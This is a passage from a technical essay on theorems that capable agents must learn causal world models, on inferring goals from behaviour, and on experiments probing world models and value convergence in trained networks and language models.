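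With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 free transition probabilities. Answering one independent yes-or-no question about each probability, such as whether it is above its median, could take up to 1,900 bits. So success at one goal in one environment is weak evidence that an agent has a detailed world model.

The exact figure depends on the distribution from which the environments are drawn. Harwood and colleagues prove it for a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities, and for any other distribution that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. For other distributions, n log₂ m is an upper limit. If a lever has the same effect in every room, for example, the agent's choice in one room suggests its choice in the next, so the whole policy reveals less. The result also requires an agent that sees the full state,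 never randomizes, and bases its choice only on the current state. Richens and colleagues tested their own theorem in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, but its transitions were sparse, so the uniform distribution doesn't describe it.

The amount of information doesn't depend on the reward, but its content usually does. An agent that wants to be in the kitchen reveals which actions lead there, while one that wants to be in the garden may reveal something quite different. The two-room case is an exception, because an agent that wants to be in the first room makes the opposite choice everywhere, and its policy reveals the same two facts.

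### Opposite goals, same model

The same thing happens in the 2024 theorem. In the earlier example with X and Y, an agent had utility 1 if its guess D equalled Y. Suppose a second agent has utility 1 if D differs from Y. As before, an observer mixes do(X = 0) with do(Y = 1), choosing do(X = 0) with probability q. The first agent guesses 0 if q is above 5/7 and 1 if it is below, while the second guesses 1 above 5/7 and 0 below.

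The two agents make opposite decisions but have the same switch point. An observer who knows both utilities recovers the same probabilities for the whole network from either agent, including the 0.7. We therefore couldn't tell from the recovered model alone which agent it came from.

However, a goal can require more knowledge than its opposite. Suppose a doctor can give one of two medicines, each of which cures a different disease, or a poison that always kills. A doctor who wants the patient to live has to know which disease the patient is likely to have, while one who wants the patient to die can give the poison without a diagnosis. The poison is the second doctor's best choice under every distribution, so that task violates domain dependence and the theorem doesn't apply to it. This asymmetry can't arise with only two options, because if one option is always best for a goal, the other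 is always best for the opposite goal.

The 2025 theorem assumes that someone else supplies the goals and that the agent is competent at all of them, so it doesn't show what the agent would do without a supplied goal. It also doesn't distinguish unwillingness from inability. An agent that refuses to open a certain door fails at every goal that involves opening it, even if it knows exactly how the door works, so an observer who infers its knowledge from its successes may underestimate what it knows.

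### Policy, goal and model

Richens and colleagues relate these results in a triangle of policy, goal and world model, in which any two are used to find the third. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem completes the triangle by recovering a world model from a policy and a goal.

The 2024 proof requires a known goal because the observer infers a probability by comparing it with a known difference in utility. If the observer is wrong about the utility, the inferred probability will be wrong too. Suppose an agent values a correct guess of 0 twice as much as a correct guess of 1, but the observer thinks it values them equally. When the observer mixes do(X = 1) with do(Y = 0), the agent changes its guess at q = 20/27, so the observer infers that Y = 1 has probability 0.675 under do(X =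 1) instead of the true 0.9. When the observer mixes do(X = 0) with do(Y = 1), the agent changes its guess at 10/21. The observer then infers that Y = 0 has probability 1.05 under do(X = 0), which is impossible, and so would notice the mistake.

An observer who trusts the agent's competence could avoid the mistake by first finding the agent's utility function. If do(Y = 0) happens with probability q and do(Y = 1) otherwise, the observer knows the probability of Y. This agent switches at q = 1/3, which shows that it gives a correct 0 twice the weight of a correct 1. The triangle still holds, since the observer uses the policy in a known environment to find the goal, then uses the goal to learn about an unknown environment.

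Some preferences would still remain hidden. A third agent might get utility 1 for a correct guess and a further 5 whenever Y = 1, whatever it guesses. Its guesses cannot affect Y, so the extra 5 cancels out of every comparison, and it behaves exactly like the first agent. Similarly, a weather forecaster who is paid for accuracy makes the same forecasts whether she hopes for rain or sun. This seriously limits what we could learn about preferences from the 2024 theorem. In an unmediated task, an agent's decisions don't affect the environment, so they can't reveal how the agent would like the environment to turn out.

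### How far behaviour identifies a goal

In mediated tasks such preferences can affect what an agent does, but they are still hard to infer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in a known environment. Let R list the reward in each state, let P_π contain the transition probabilities under the policy, and let P_a contain those for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

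(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy, so the condition means that the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

Many rewards usually satisfy this condition. Suppose a robot always walks from the hall through the kitchen to the garden and stays there. It may like only the garden, or like the kitchen half as much as the garden, or slightly dislike the kitchen but pass through it to reach the garden. A reward that is the same everywhere fits too, since any behavior is equally good for an agent that doesn't care what happens.

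Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity by changing the environment. They distinguish two kinds. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they hardly represent different goals. Constant rewards are also a case of representational ambiguity, because no experiment can rule them out. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

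To find out how much the robot likes the kitchen, for instance, an experimenter could make it choose between staying in the kitchen for good and a lottery that puts it in the garden with probability q and in the hall otherwise. If the hall is worth 0 and the garden 1, the robot switches to the lottery once q exceeds the kitchen's value. Each lottery can halve the range of possible values, so ten lotteries locate the value to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of environments is enough in general, if the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. Similarly, finding an agent's model requires many goals.

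With only one environment, how often an agent chooses each action can help identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, and they offer a solution for agents that get a bonus for spreading their choices. The better an action is than the alternatives, the more often such an agent picks it, so its choice frequencies show how much it prefers one action to another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that some ambiguity may be harmless, depending on how the reward will be used. The true reward doesn't need to be identified if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best policy in the situations that matter for that use.

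These methods assume a known relation between what an agent wants and what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly must still work out which reward and planner produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, since for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

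Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify their preferences. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do. Both add almost nothing to a description of the policy, whereas a realistic account of the person's wishes and biases is likely to be more complex. A third explanation reverses the reward in the realistic account and assumes a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. It is about as simple as the realistic account, since it only adds two reversals.

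In the example with X and Y, an agent that wants D to equal Y and always chooses well makes the same guesses under every intervention as an agent that wants D to differ from Y and always chooses as badly as possible. More interventions therefore won't tell the two agents apart.

This last ambiguity is arguably just a matter of wording. If someone reliably and skilfully did the worst thing by their own standards, most of us would say that they wanted the opposite of what they claimed. Intermediate cases are more troubling. A person who plans to diet but keeps eating cake may prefer the cake, or may prefer to be healthy and lack self-control. Someone who wants to help has to decide whether the mistake is planning to diet or eating the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as a mistake normative. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and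 take this as a sign that humans share these assumptions.

The 2024 theorem avoids the problem by assuming low regret, which means that the agent performs well as measured by a stated utility. It doesn't require the agent to want that. A student who answers every exam question correctly shows that she knows the subject, whether she loves it or only wants the diploma. Likewise, the utility could be a score that researchers chose, and the agent could be earning it for the sake of something else.

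### Beliefs and goals from preferences alone

Representation theorems seem to do what the triangle rules out. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that if a person's preferences among all possible gambles satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility, and the preferences determine both the utility and the probabilities. Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont have extended the idea to subjective causality, with axioms under which a causal model can describe an agent's behaviour.

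Savage can derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences partly because his theorem uses a person's complete ranking of all gambles, while a policy shows only the top-ranked option. He also assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens. Someone who is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry may think that rain has a probability of 1/2. Or they may think the probability is 1/3 and find money twice as useful when it rains, because they will need a taxi. Savage's axioms exclude the second explanation.

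The probabilities are also subjective, so they needn't match the world. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses at random. It may be possible to fit a utility and a world model to its behaviour, but the agent needs no knowledge to behave that way. The 2024 and 2025 theorems do recover facts about the real environment, because they assume that the agent succeeds in it. A representation theorem assumes that the agent's choices are consistent, which they can be even if its beliefs are false.

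### Predicting an agent in new conditions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who has seen an agent in only one environment, or a few. This is more realistic than an observer who can watch the agent under every intervention, and so has nothing left to predict. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent acts on its own causal model, which correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

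In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Among the 40% of patients who have good blood pressure, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. The system must then choose for a new group of patients, who all also take a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The system might seem certain to choose treatment 1.

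But the other three patients in five used to have poor blood pressure, and nobody has seen how the treatments work on people like them once a drug has improved it. Each treatment might work for all of them or for none. In the new group, treatment 1 could therefore have a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between −40 and 80 percentage points, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data, and the observer doesn't know which of them the system has learned. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time.

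The prediction improves when the new conditions resemble the old ones. If the success rates among patients with good blood pressure were the same, but more than two thirds of the original patients had it, treatment 1 would be better even in the worst case, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0. Evidence from additional environments can also narrow the range. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can never rule out any decision.

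Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. Suppose the system has developed its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that it agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure counts a patient as healthy. The guaranteed lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1, by the system's measure, then drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer can't assume any link between the two measures, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour gives no basis for predicting the system's choice.

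An observer also cannot infer some morally important beliefs from an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if the agent believes that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of the women who receive it. The agent may believe that the treatment would have worked for all of those women had they been men, or for none of them, and its behaviour would be identical. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair.

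### What follows for the orthogonality thesis

These results fit in several ways with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Agents with opposite utilities can have the same causal model, and by Theorem 3, one correct model can serve any utility that depends on the model's variables. An agent that satisfies the 2025 theorem can use the same knowledge of a door to keep it open or keep it shut, depending on which it is asked to do. An agent's goals affect which variables it has to model, as in the example of the two insurers, but knowing about those variables doesn't commit it to a particular goal.

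All of the theorems are conditional. They assume an agent that does well by some utility, or at many goals, and show that its policy contains a model. Because the utility is assumed, the theorems cannot show where it came from or whether learning the model might have changed it. Theorem 3 proves that a suitable policy exists for each utility and that someone with the model could compute it, but not that any learning process would produce an agent that follows it. Richens and Everitt similarly note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will learn one.

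The theorems are compatible with any utility function that meets their conditions, but they do not prove the orthogonality thesis, because they do not cover which agents a training process produces. Someone who rejects the thesis could accept all of the theorems and still argue, without contradicting the proofs, that any process capable of producing a robust agent's causal model would also push the agent towards certain goals.

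## Experiments that test for world models in simulated agents and trained networks

Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces agents that meet the theorems' conditions. Some researchers have run the proofs as algorithms on simulated agents whose knowledge they control. Others have trained neural networks on data from a simple world and looked for signs that the networks had learned how that world works.

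### Recovering a causal graph from simulated decisions

Richens and Everitt tried their procedure in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each has two hidden binary variables, X and Y, joined by a causal arrow, and an agent that makes a single yes-or-no decision. The probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow are random.

A motivating example is a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases, but treatments can remove them, and how well pain relief works depends on which disease a patient has. An observer cures one disease across the population, sees how the doctor's prescriptions change, and works out how common the diseases are and which one causes the other. The algorithm needs four switch points, one each for do(X = 0), do(X = 1), do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1).

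To simulate an imperfect agent, Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision in each case and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision fell within the permitted regret. They expressed this regret as a share of how much the decision matters before any intervention. With a limit of 30%, the procedure found the correct arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

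Describing an agent as having 30% regret makes it sound worse than it is, and so makes the procedure look better than it is. In the earlier example with X and Y, guessing 1 is right 60% of the time before any intervention and guessing 0 is right 40% of the time. The difference is 0.2, and 30% of that gives a δ of only 0.06. Under do(Y = 1) a wrong guess loses a full point, so this agent never guesses wrong there.

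The simulated agents' mistakes are also random, which makes the observer's inference easier. When the observer mixes do(X = 0) with do(Y = 1), an agent with δ = 0.06 can guess either way while q is between about 0.67 and 0.76. If the agent tosses a coin throughout this range, the observer places the switch point in the middle, at 5/7, which is correct. If it always guessed 1 there, the observer would infer a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.70. Errors from coin tosses fail to cancel out only when the range reaches q = 0 or q = 1, which happens when one of the two interventions leaves little at stake. Probabilities would probably be harder to infer from an agent with a consistent bias than these results suggest.

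The published algorithm concludes that X causes Y whenever two estimated probabilities differ at all. Estimates from an imperfect agent almost never match exactly, so the algorithm as printed would nearly always give this answer and would be right about half the time. The 90% accuracy presumably comes from a version with some tolerance for error, which Richens and Everitt don't specify.

Recovering a causal graph from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent understood the causal structure before anyone intervened. Richens and Everitt suggest that the doctor in the example could adapt to each intervention by trial and error, prescribing at random and watching the symptoms. A doctor who works this way needn't know that the two diseases exist. Together, the prescriptions from all the populations still determine the causal graph, but the information comes from a new experiment in each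 population, and the doctor may never have had all of it at once. The algorithm works equally well on this doctor and on the one in the earlier example, who has to know the causes already.

### Recovering transition probabilities from choices between goals

Richens and colleagues tested agents that had to learn a model of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state leads to at most five different states. Each agent first acted at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps and built its model from what it observed. It then used this model to choose between goals such as "the door opens r times in a row" and "the door stays shut s times in a row", and the recovery algorithm had access only to these choices.

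These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities, for three of the eleven lengths of training and three of the ten goal depths:

| Depth of the goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues trained ten agents for each length of training, and the results varied little between them, with standard deviations below 0.01.

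They report that the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of goal depth, like the bound in their theorem. "Depth" here means the greatest depth at which an agent could keep its average regret down to 0.04, so the result compares agents of different ability. Asking a single agent about deeper goals soon stops reducing the error, and the table shows hardly any improvement beyond a depth of 50.

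The length of the agent's training matters more. At depth 600, training 20 times as long cuts the error by a factor of 5. This is close to the square root of 20, the factor by which estimates from simple counting would improve. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. The observed frequency of an event with a probability of 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average after 100 tries. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to lie in the agent's model, whose mistakes the algorithm reproduced.

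Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's worst-case assumption, but the recovery still worked. For deep goals, a very small error in the agent's beliefs can cause complete failure. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 and the agent believes the probability is 0.33. If the agent has to choose between 108 openings in a row and 300 failures in a row, it will choose the openings, which are about ten billion times less likely. Its relative failure rate is practically 1, although its belief is off by only 0.03 and neither run would ever happen in practice. Failures at shallow goals presumably have other causes, such as not knowing a route to the right state. The experiment gives good reason to think that the worst-case assumption is stricter than recovery requires, at least when an agent has explored its whole environment fairly evenly.

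The larger limitation is that Richens and colleagues built these agents around a model, so the experiment could not have shown that they lacked one. A more demanding test would use an agent trained only on reward, with no component designed for prediction.

### Worked examples with two agents and with time

Ceriscioli and Mohan demonstrate their algorithm on worked examples in which the observer can query an optimal policy. In one, two agents cooperate to maximise a shared utility, but the observer can query only one of them. The observer checks the possible causal arrows one at a time. Changing X while Z stays fixed alters the probabilities of Y, but changing Z while X stays fixed does not, so X is a direct cause of Y and Z isn't.

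Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider an observer who studies a farm's irrigation system on two consecutive days in the rainy season. The soil is already saturated, so the algorithm would find that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture. This is correct for those two days but wrong for the dry season. They suggest repeating the procedure for each period or including the date in the description of the environment, though including the date means the agent must also perform well under interventions on it.

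Their estimate of the running time includes a term n³b²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any variable can take. Going from ten binary variables to twenty raises this term from about a billion to almost nine million billion. Ceriscioli (2026) summarizes his thesis project in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* and names scalable algorithms as a next step, along with ways to learn what suboptimal agents believe about causes.

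Like the theorems, all these tests examine behaviour under interventions or new goals. They confirm that a world model can be recovered from agents that meet the theorems' conditions or come close. They can't show that large trained systems meet those conditions, because the researchers either calculated the best decisions themselves or gave the agent a model to plan with.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that a network can acquire a model nobody built into it comes from *Emergent World Representations*, a 2022 paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a network, now usually called Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a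 board on which one disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

This test is evidence that the network uses what the probes found, but the researchers intervened on the network, not on the game. Nobody changed the rules and checked whether the network still performed well, which would have been closer to the 2024 theorem. Richens and colleagues also point out that "world model" in this research often means a representation of the current state, such as the position on the board, while in their theorem it means the ability to predict what an action will lead to. They add that the probes have to be trained too, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or the two combined.

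The choice of variables also matters. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work on Othello by Neel Nanda and colleagues, in which probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers described the discs by colour or as "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move.

The two descriptions are related by XOR, like Y and Z in the earlier example, since a disc's colour follows from whether it is "mine" and whether Black is about to move. The simplest probes are linear, so they only add up weighted signals, which cannot compute XOR. A linear probe for black and white could therefore fail on a network that perfectly represents "mine" and "theirs". A failed probe may show only that the researchers looked for the wrong variables. "Mine" and "theirs" also suit this task better, because the rule for a legal move is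 the same for both players.

### Good predictions of orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on how a network stores information, so they look at how a trained network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. In the Othello version, they give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a small sample of labelled games. Then they examine its predictions for other games, and repeat the process many times with new labels.

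If the network generalises by board position, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and often make different predictions for two that lead to different positions. Vafa and colleagues measure both, because a network that predicted 0 for everything would pass the first test and completely fail the second.

In Othello and in simple lattice problems, the networks had only a weak tendency to generalise by the true state, and tended instead to generalise by which moves were legal next. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues. Two positions can allow the same moves now and different moves later, so a network that predicts whole games well has to keep track of the difference, but it need not use that information when it learns a new task.

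In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit these predictions returned a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different parts of the data.

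This does not refute the theorems, which apply only to agents that stay competent when conditions or goals change. The orbit network's training included no examples in which a planet was pushed or a sun's mass changed. Johannes Kepler could predict undisturbed orbits from the geometry of ellipses long before Isaac Newton explained them with forces, so a network that only has to continue such orbits does not need to model forces. The theorems suggest that a system without this knowledge will do badly on some changed task, and Vafa and colleagues did find that networks that scored better on their test also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the true state.

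The result is also less damning under the definitions in the theorems. Under the 2025 definition, accurately predicting the next state counts as having a world model, so the network had one for undisturbed planets. The 2024 theorem doesn't require a compact law either, since a huge table of correct responses would satisfy it. But the experiment does show that accurate prediction in one set of conditions is poor evidence of the broad competence that the theorems assume.

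### From Kepler to Newton

The failure also depended on the network's design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced it to three design choices and changed them.

One was the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Every bin started with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover a bin's position from its list. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation, which, if all bins count equally, means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

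Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map can't compute the distance between two bodies, let alone a force that depends on it. This conclusion is a little hasty because, as they acknowledge, the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. It predicted orbits well, so it must have contained usable information about position somewhere.

They then studied smaller networks trained on sine waves to see when a good map emerges. If D is the amount of data and V the number of bins, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

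0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

When the number of bins doubles, keeping the map equally good therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins was the most effective remedy, though bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors build up, whereas bins round some of them away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training to make the network less sensitive to these errors. Plain coordinates then did better than bins with every amount of data they tried, and the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits.

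To get from ellipses to forces, they shortened the network's memory. If the time step Δt is small, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(r(t)) Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. A network that sees the whole orbit can fit a curve to it and extend the curve. A network that sees only the last few positions cannot, and Liu and colleagues found that such networks developed internal representations of the force.

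The two methods give the same predictions on undisturbed orbits, so accuracy there doesn't show which one a network uses. Their predictions differ after an intervention, such as a collision that knocks a planet into a new orbit. The force method predicts correctly again once it has two positions from after the collision, but a curve fitted to the whole record mixes the old orbit with the new one.

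A short memory can also be a disadvantage. The suns in this dataset all have the same mass. If that mass doubled, a network given only two positions could not detect the change, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three. A longer record would contain the necessary information, although a network trained on a single mass might not use it correctly. A network can therefore be robust to collisions but not to changes in mass, so a force representation alone doesn't guarantee the robustness that the 2024 theorem assumes.

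A direct test would compare a network's predictions for two systems that are identical except for one change. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) does this by changing one parameter of a simulated planetary system while keeping the other random choices the same. It gives the network 32 frames and has it generate the next 128. This is closer to the theorem's conditions than searching for force laws in undisturbed orbits, because it intervenes on the environment and measures behaviour. But the network still only makes predictions, not decisions.

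### Interventions in the training data

Many training sets are records of what experts did. If the experts always react to a situation in the same way, a network trained on these records can't separate the effects of their actions from the effects of whatever prompted them. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, instead of when the light turns green.

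Ghosh's remedy is to have each agent take a random action with probability σ at each step and otherwise do what the expert would do, so σ measures the strength of the intervention. Ghosh trained world models on records of this behavior from three coordination tasks with two to four agents. The models' errors fell as σ increased, by up to a factor of 100 when the agents later followed an adversarial policy. Ghosh also proved an upper bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√σ.

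Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs predicted better, but only because graph accuracy and prediction both improved as σ increased. Among models with the same σ the association disappeared, and a model with no graph did as well as one with a graph when both had the same data. A graph did help when the agents saw only part of the environment or when the layout was new, but a corrupted graph was worse than none.

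A network without an explicit graph can therefore predict the effects of actions if its training data included enough variation in those actions. Ghosh's experiment evaluates predictors, not agents that have to keep their regret low, so it doesn't test the theorems. It also intervenes only on actions. Random actions by drivers would help a network learn what accelerating does, but not what would happen if the traffic light failed.

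### Similar representations in different networks

If capable agents must share causal concepts, we might hope to find similar structures inside different networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they measured how often the items closest together in a vision network's representations of pictures were also closest together in a language model's representations of the captions. This overlap was greater for more capable language models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

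The hypothesis concerns internal representations, and the evidence for it is observational. Two networks could represent the same correlations but different causal relations, just as the two worlds of X and Y have the same records but different causal arrows.

Perfect agreement also wouldn't show that two networks use the same variables. In the earlier example of two particles on a line, one network might represent their positions, and another the sum and difference of those positions. Switching from positions to their sum and difference multiplies every distance between two states by √2, so each state keeps the same nearest neighbours and the networks would agree perfectly. Two networks with the same causal knowledge might also have low agreement, because stretching one variable can change which states are neighbours without losing any information. The theorems are about behaviour, so they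 would still be true if the hypothesis were false.

### How one could test a language-model agent

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls it unnatural that the policy oracle receives each intervention as an input. Language models can receive interventions in roughly this way, because a user can describe them in words. An observer could describe the clinic to a language model, say that a share q of the patients received painkillers regardless of their illness, ask for a diagnosis, and vary q until the answer changes.

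This would be practical for small problems. With five binary variables, the general procedure has to locate 80 switch points. If the answer changes only once as q rises, ten questions can locate each switch point to within about a thousandth, so the whole test takes 800 questions. It takes about 51,000 with ten variables and more than 100 million with twenty.

If the description included all the probabilities, the model would only have to do arithmetic, and the observer would only recover numbers already in the description. If it left them out, the answers would reflect what the model believes about clinics in general, perhaps from textbooks. The theorem assumes low regret, so someone would then have to check the model's decisions against results in real clinics. If the answers changed back and forth many times as q increased, that would show that the model is not close to optimal in this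 task, but it would not contradict the theorem.

An agent's answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from how it acts, and the theorems are about how it acts. Ceriscioli suggests that such methods could, for example, show which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate in pursuit of its goals. To learn this from the agent's actions, an observer would also have to know those goals, since an agent may leave something alone because it has nothing to gain by manipulating it.

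## Experiments on the preferences of AI systems with similar knowledge

The theorems don't imply that capable agents will want the same things, since agents with opposite utilities can use the same causal model. Preferences might still converge for some other reason. Language models are well suited to testing this, because researchers can offer the same choices to many of them.

### Larger models make more similar choices

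In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

They then fitted utilities to the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so its utility for an outcome x is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that it prefers x to y is

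P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

These utilities fit the choices of more capable models better, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence.

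Some of this convergence may only reflect better measurement. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is random error. Their measured utilities then have a correlation of 0.5. If error falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9 with no change in preferences. Smaller models answer less consistently, so they would look less alike even if their preferences were identical.

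Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers and had them start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose which questions to answer, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of ten kinds of question was 0.79. When they chose between work tasks from nine industries, it was about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly below. On the work tasks, strong models tended to resemble other strong models, and weak models tended to resemble other weak ones. Random error can't easily explain this, because it would make weak models resemble no other models.

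Agreement also depends on what the models are free to do. When Wang and colleagues let them write about anything, 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative. When the models had a computer and web search, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports the highest correlations, 0.99 to 1.00 between the value choices of ten leading models across 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation between models and human participants was also 0.99, so the test hardly distinguishes the models from one another or from the human participants. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that models cluster tightly at the edge of the range of human values, with small open models more scattered than large closed ones.

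### Whether the choices express preferences

A ranking that fits one list of outcomes may not extend to others. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making outcomes gradually better. For example, a model that prefers a treatment that halves a disease's symptoms over a new park should also prefer a complete cure over the park. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often.

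Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini in 54%. With reasoning, the figures were 59% and 74%. The standard is strict, since a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But the larger model did worse both times, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with capability. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, but on work tasks the trend was not statistically significant after they excluded models that often chose an option because of its position.

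Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices by seven recent models, but that using those preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on how well the models worked. Two models that give the same answers to a questionnaire could therefore differ in the utility that their decisions maximise, which is the utility that matters for the 2024 theorem.

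### Shared data as the explanation

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the convergence comes from overlapping pretraining data, the text from which models first learn to predict words. Larger models learn more of what this text has in common, including its judgments about what is good. Their preferences would then become more alike as they became more capable, even if knowing more about the world gave them no reason to want anything in particular.

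Several findings fit this explanation. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that Chinese language models also lean towards American values, and only slightly less when questioned in Chinese. It suggests training data as a probable cause, along with distillation (training one model on another's answers). *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces similarities in models' writing to their state before fine-tuning, the further training on smaller, more specific datasets that follows pretraining. Fine-tuning amplified the similarities. The study did not examine the pretraining text.

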